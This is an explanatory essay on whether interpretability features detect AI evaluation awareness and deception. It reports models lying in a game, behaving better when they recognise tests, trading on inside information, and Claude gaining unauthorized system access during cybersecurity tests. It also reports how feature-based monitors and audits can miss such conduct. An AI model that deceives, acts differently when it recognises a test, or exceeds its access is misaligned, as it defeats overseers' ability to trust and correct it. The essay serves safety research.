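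Suppression may also have changed something besides awareness. In the scenario with the students, Claude normally refused to delete the files. When the researchers suppressed the contrast between "testing" and "conversation", it deleted them without discussing the decision, which is unusual for misbehaviour without steering. Anthropic suggests that the steering may have weakened Claude's reasoning or made it take every available action without thinking about ethics. A direction could also combine awareness with ethical behaviour. Anthropic considers this less likely because neither the prompts nor the examples for the features refer to ethics.

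Suppressing the "fake or suspicious content" feature in longer audits made Claude more willing to follow harmful instructions. Another possible explanation for this is that Claude became less suspicious in general, since a less suspicious person also goes along with dubious requests more readily. Researchers could test this by suppressing the feature while Claude handles ordinary email that includes a phishing message. If the feature only helps Claude recognise tests, Claude should still notice the fraud.

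Anthropic also examined whether the four features from the comparison of versions affected the model's behaviour without steering. It ran an earlier version of the model ten times on each honeypot. In the runs where the model didn't mention a test, the features' activity predicted misaligned actions better than chance, but only weakly. This suggests that the features play some part in the model's normal behaviour and that most of the variation has other causes.

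Suppression raised misaligned actions from zero to one or a few in 50 runs in scenarios about sabotaging research, but the rate stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crime. Even the highest rate in the honeypots was below the 11% of the older Claude Sonnet 4 without steering. Anthropic concludes that Claude's good behaviour depends partly on evaluation awareness but that its alignment also genuinely improved. However, the honeypots closely resembled scenarios from its training, so the model may have learned how to behave in that kind of scenario in particular. It may behave better or worse in real use.

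The results for the next model, Claude Opus 4.5, are harder to interpret. Anthropic did not train it on scenarios like the honeypots. When Anthropic suppressed similar directions, the model mentioned tests less often, but its rate of misbehaviour hardly changed. Its good behaviour may no longer have depended on awareness of being tested. But the model still mentioned tests in some runs, so some awareness may have remained and affected its behaviour. Stronger steering might stop it mentioning tests altogether, but it might still recognise them.

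### "Deception" features while models lie

For labels about deception, researchers can set up situations in which they know the model's statement is false. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) gave 38 models the transcript of a game in which the model secretly leads one of two teams. The other players demand to know which side it is on, and it will probably lose if it tells the truth. Every model lied at least once, although they ran only 2 to 30 trials per model.

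The researchers then looked at SAE features for one of Google's Gemma models. Features labeled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive during most of the lies. Of the features they expected to activate, only "secrecy in interactions" did so reliably. In Llama 3.3 70B, they steered with more than a hundred features related to deception, and none stopped the model from lying. Steering with a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas.

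At least three explanations are possible. The labels may be wrong, so that the feature for "deception and betrayal" actually tracks something else. The labels may be right as content labels, in which case the features respond to texts about deception and have no role in producing it. Or the model may not need a deception feature in order to lie. It could work out which statement will help it win and then write that statement, using ordinary features for the game and the teams, much as models use an ordinary "accountant" feature to plan. The explanations predict different results:

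| Explanation | Feature while the model reads about a fraud | Feature during a lie that doesn't mention deceit | A direction that separates lies from honest answers in many settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label is wrong | No consistent response | No consistent response | May exist |
| The feature stands for the topic of deception | Active | Inactive | May exist |
| Lying needs no deception feature | Either | Inactive | Doesn't exist |

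*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) provides evidence against the third explanation, at least for the closely related Llama-3.1-70B. Some of the model's lies followed an instruction to deceive, and others were spontaneous responses to an incentive. The directions for the two kinds had a cosine similarity of 0.52 when the model invented something and 0.44 when it left something out, compared with about 0.01 by chance. Steering against the direction from instructed lies turned 97% of invented answers honest, and steering against the one from spontaneous lies turned 86% honest, compared with 35% for random directions, although the number of scenarios was small.

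Lies in that model therefore seem to share something that a feature could represent. The remaining explanations for why the features were inactive in the game are that their labels are wrong or that they represent deception as a topic. An easy way to distinguish between these would be to measure the features while the models process news stories about fraud. The model may also have only been playing a character who bluffs, in which case the features should have been inactive.

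DeLeeuw and colleagues are more optimistic about using many features without labels. In 149 scenarios that tempted a Llama model to trade on inside information, the overall pattern of feature activity differed between runs where it traded and runs where it refused. But the labels they looked up for the most distinctive features included "trade execution code patterns" and "quantity fields in structured data". A run with a trade contains a trade order, so these features may have been active on the order itself. The difference in activity may therefore be evidence that the model traded, but not that it deceived anyone.

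### What a flag means and what silence means

Suppose a "deception" feature works fairly well. Reviewers have 10,000 transcripts, 20 of which contain deception. The feature flags 80% of the deceptive transcripts and 1% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| No deception | 100 | 9,880 | 9,980 |

Only 16 of the 116 flagged transcripts, or about 14%, contain deception, but the reviewers can read all 116. Deception is also rarer among the unflagged transcripts, at 4 in 9,884 (0.04%), than in the whole set, where the rate is 0.2%.

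Now suppose the feature tracks the topic of deception. It flags 1% of transcripts, mostly novels and reports of fraud, whether or not the model is deceiving anyone. The reviewers read the roughly 100 flagged transcripts and probably find no real case. All or nearly all of the 20 cases are among the 9,900 transcripts the feature didn't flag, where the rate is still 0.2%. If the reviewers trust the label, they will conclude that the model doesn't deceive people, and they will have read nothing that shows otherwise.

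That mistake is worse than a false alarm because reading the flagged transcripts doesn't correct it. The reviewers could also read a random sample of the transcripts that the feature didn't flag. But even if all 20 cases were unflagged, a sample of 1,000 would miss them all about 12% of the time. Finding no deception in that sample would be some evidence for the label, but not enough to rule out deception.

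A search of this kind missed an incident, although it didn't use features. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Its search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed some transcripts with internet access. Researchers noticed these only while assembling material for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and found a fourth incident among them.

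Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million (about 2%) that were flagged and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Nearly all the flags were false alarms for this purpose, but the absence of a flag is fairly good evidence that a model did not break into a system over the internet, because doing so would almost certainly leave an address or similar trace in the transcript. The absence of a flag from a feature that depends on words like "deception" is much weaker evidence that a model did not lie, because a model can lie without using such words.

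### Would the methods detect a higher risk?

The same problem arises when a company assesses a model as a whole. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. One of its four supporting arguments relies on the alignment assessment, which includes Anthropic's behavioural tests of its models. One limitation the report lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

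METR reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was probably low as of July. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, rather than the success of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Evidence that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared. The review was relatively brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could redact or veto the review but made no redactions.

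The doubt about detection matters because a clean result is evidence of safety only if a dangerous model would probably have failed. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of being misaligned, and an aligned model passes an audit 95% of the time. A pass then reduces the chance of misalignment to about 0.6% if a misaligned model would pass 10% of the time, but only to about 3.7% if it would pass 70% of the time, perhaps because it recognises the tests.

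In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the disclosures about cybersecurity tests. Those disclosures concerned the models' actions, not changes in feature activity. Features can't supply the missing confidence until researchers know how often the features would miss the problem.

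### Which uses tolerate a loose label

How accurate a label has to be depends on what happens when it is wrong.

| Use | Cost of a wrong label | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing transcripts for people to read | Wasted reading, and cases that reviewers would probably have missed anyway | Flagged transcripts contain more real cases than random ones |
| Comparing awareness between models | A false trend | The label means the same thing in each model |
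| Estimating how a model behaves when it doesn't recognise a test | Results that look too reassuring | Suppression removes recognition and little else |
| Ruling out deception | Release of a model that deceives people | A measured rate of detection for the kinds of deception that matter |

A loose label is good enough for choosing transcripts, looking for problems in training data or suggesting a new experiment, because researchers will check the result by other means.

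Comparisons between models need more care. The rise in Anthropic's awareness score from 32% to 43% could mean that awareness influences more of newer models' choices. It could also mean that the interpretability tools work better on newer models, or that those models represent tests in a way that is easier for the investigator to recognise. Running the tools on test runs and matched real sessions for each model would show whether false alarms had also increased.

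To rule out deception, researchers need to know how many cases a feature misses, and they need known cases to measure that. If a feature catches 59 out of 59 randomly selected lies, they can be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of lies of that kind. Researchers can easily get 59 lies by instructing a model to deceive, but spontaneous lies may differ. In Luikham's experiments, probes trained on instructed lies classified other instructed lies and honest answers perfectly. When the lies were spontaneous, the probes' accuracy, averaged over lies and honest answers, was at most 89%, and they could no longer reliably tell inventions from omissions. A perfect score on instructed lies would therefore be weak evidence of how many spontaneous lies a feature misses.
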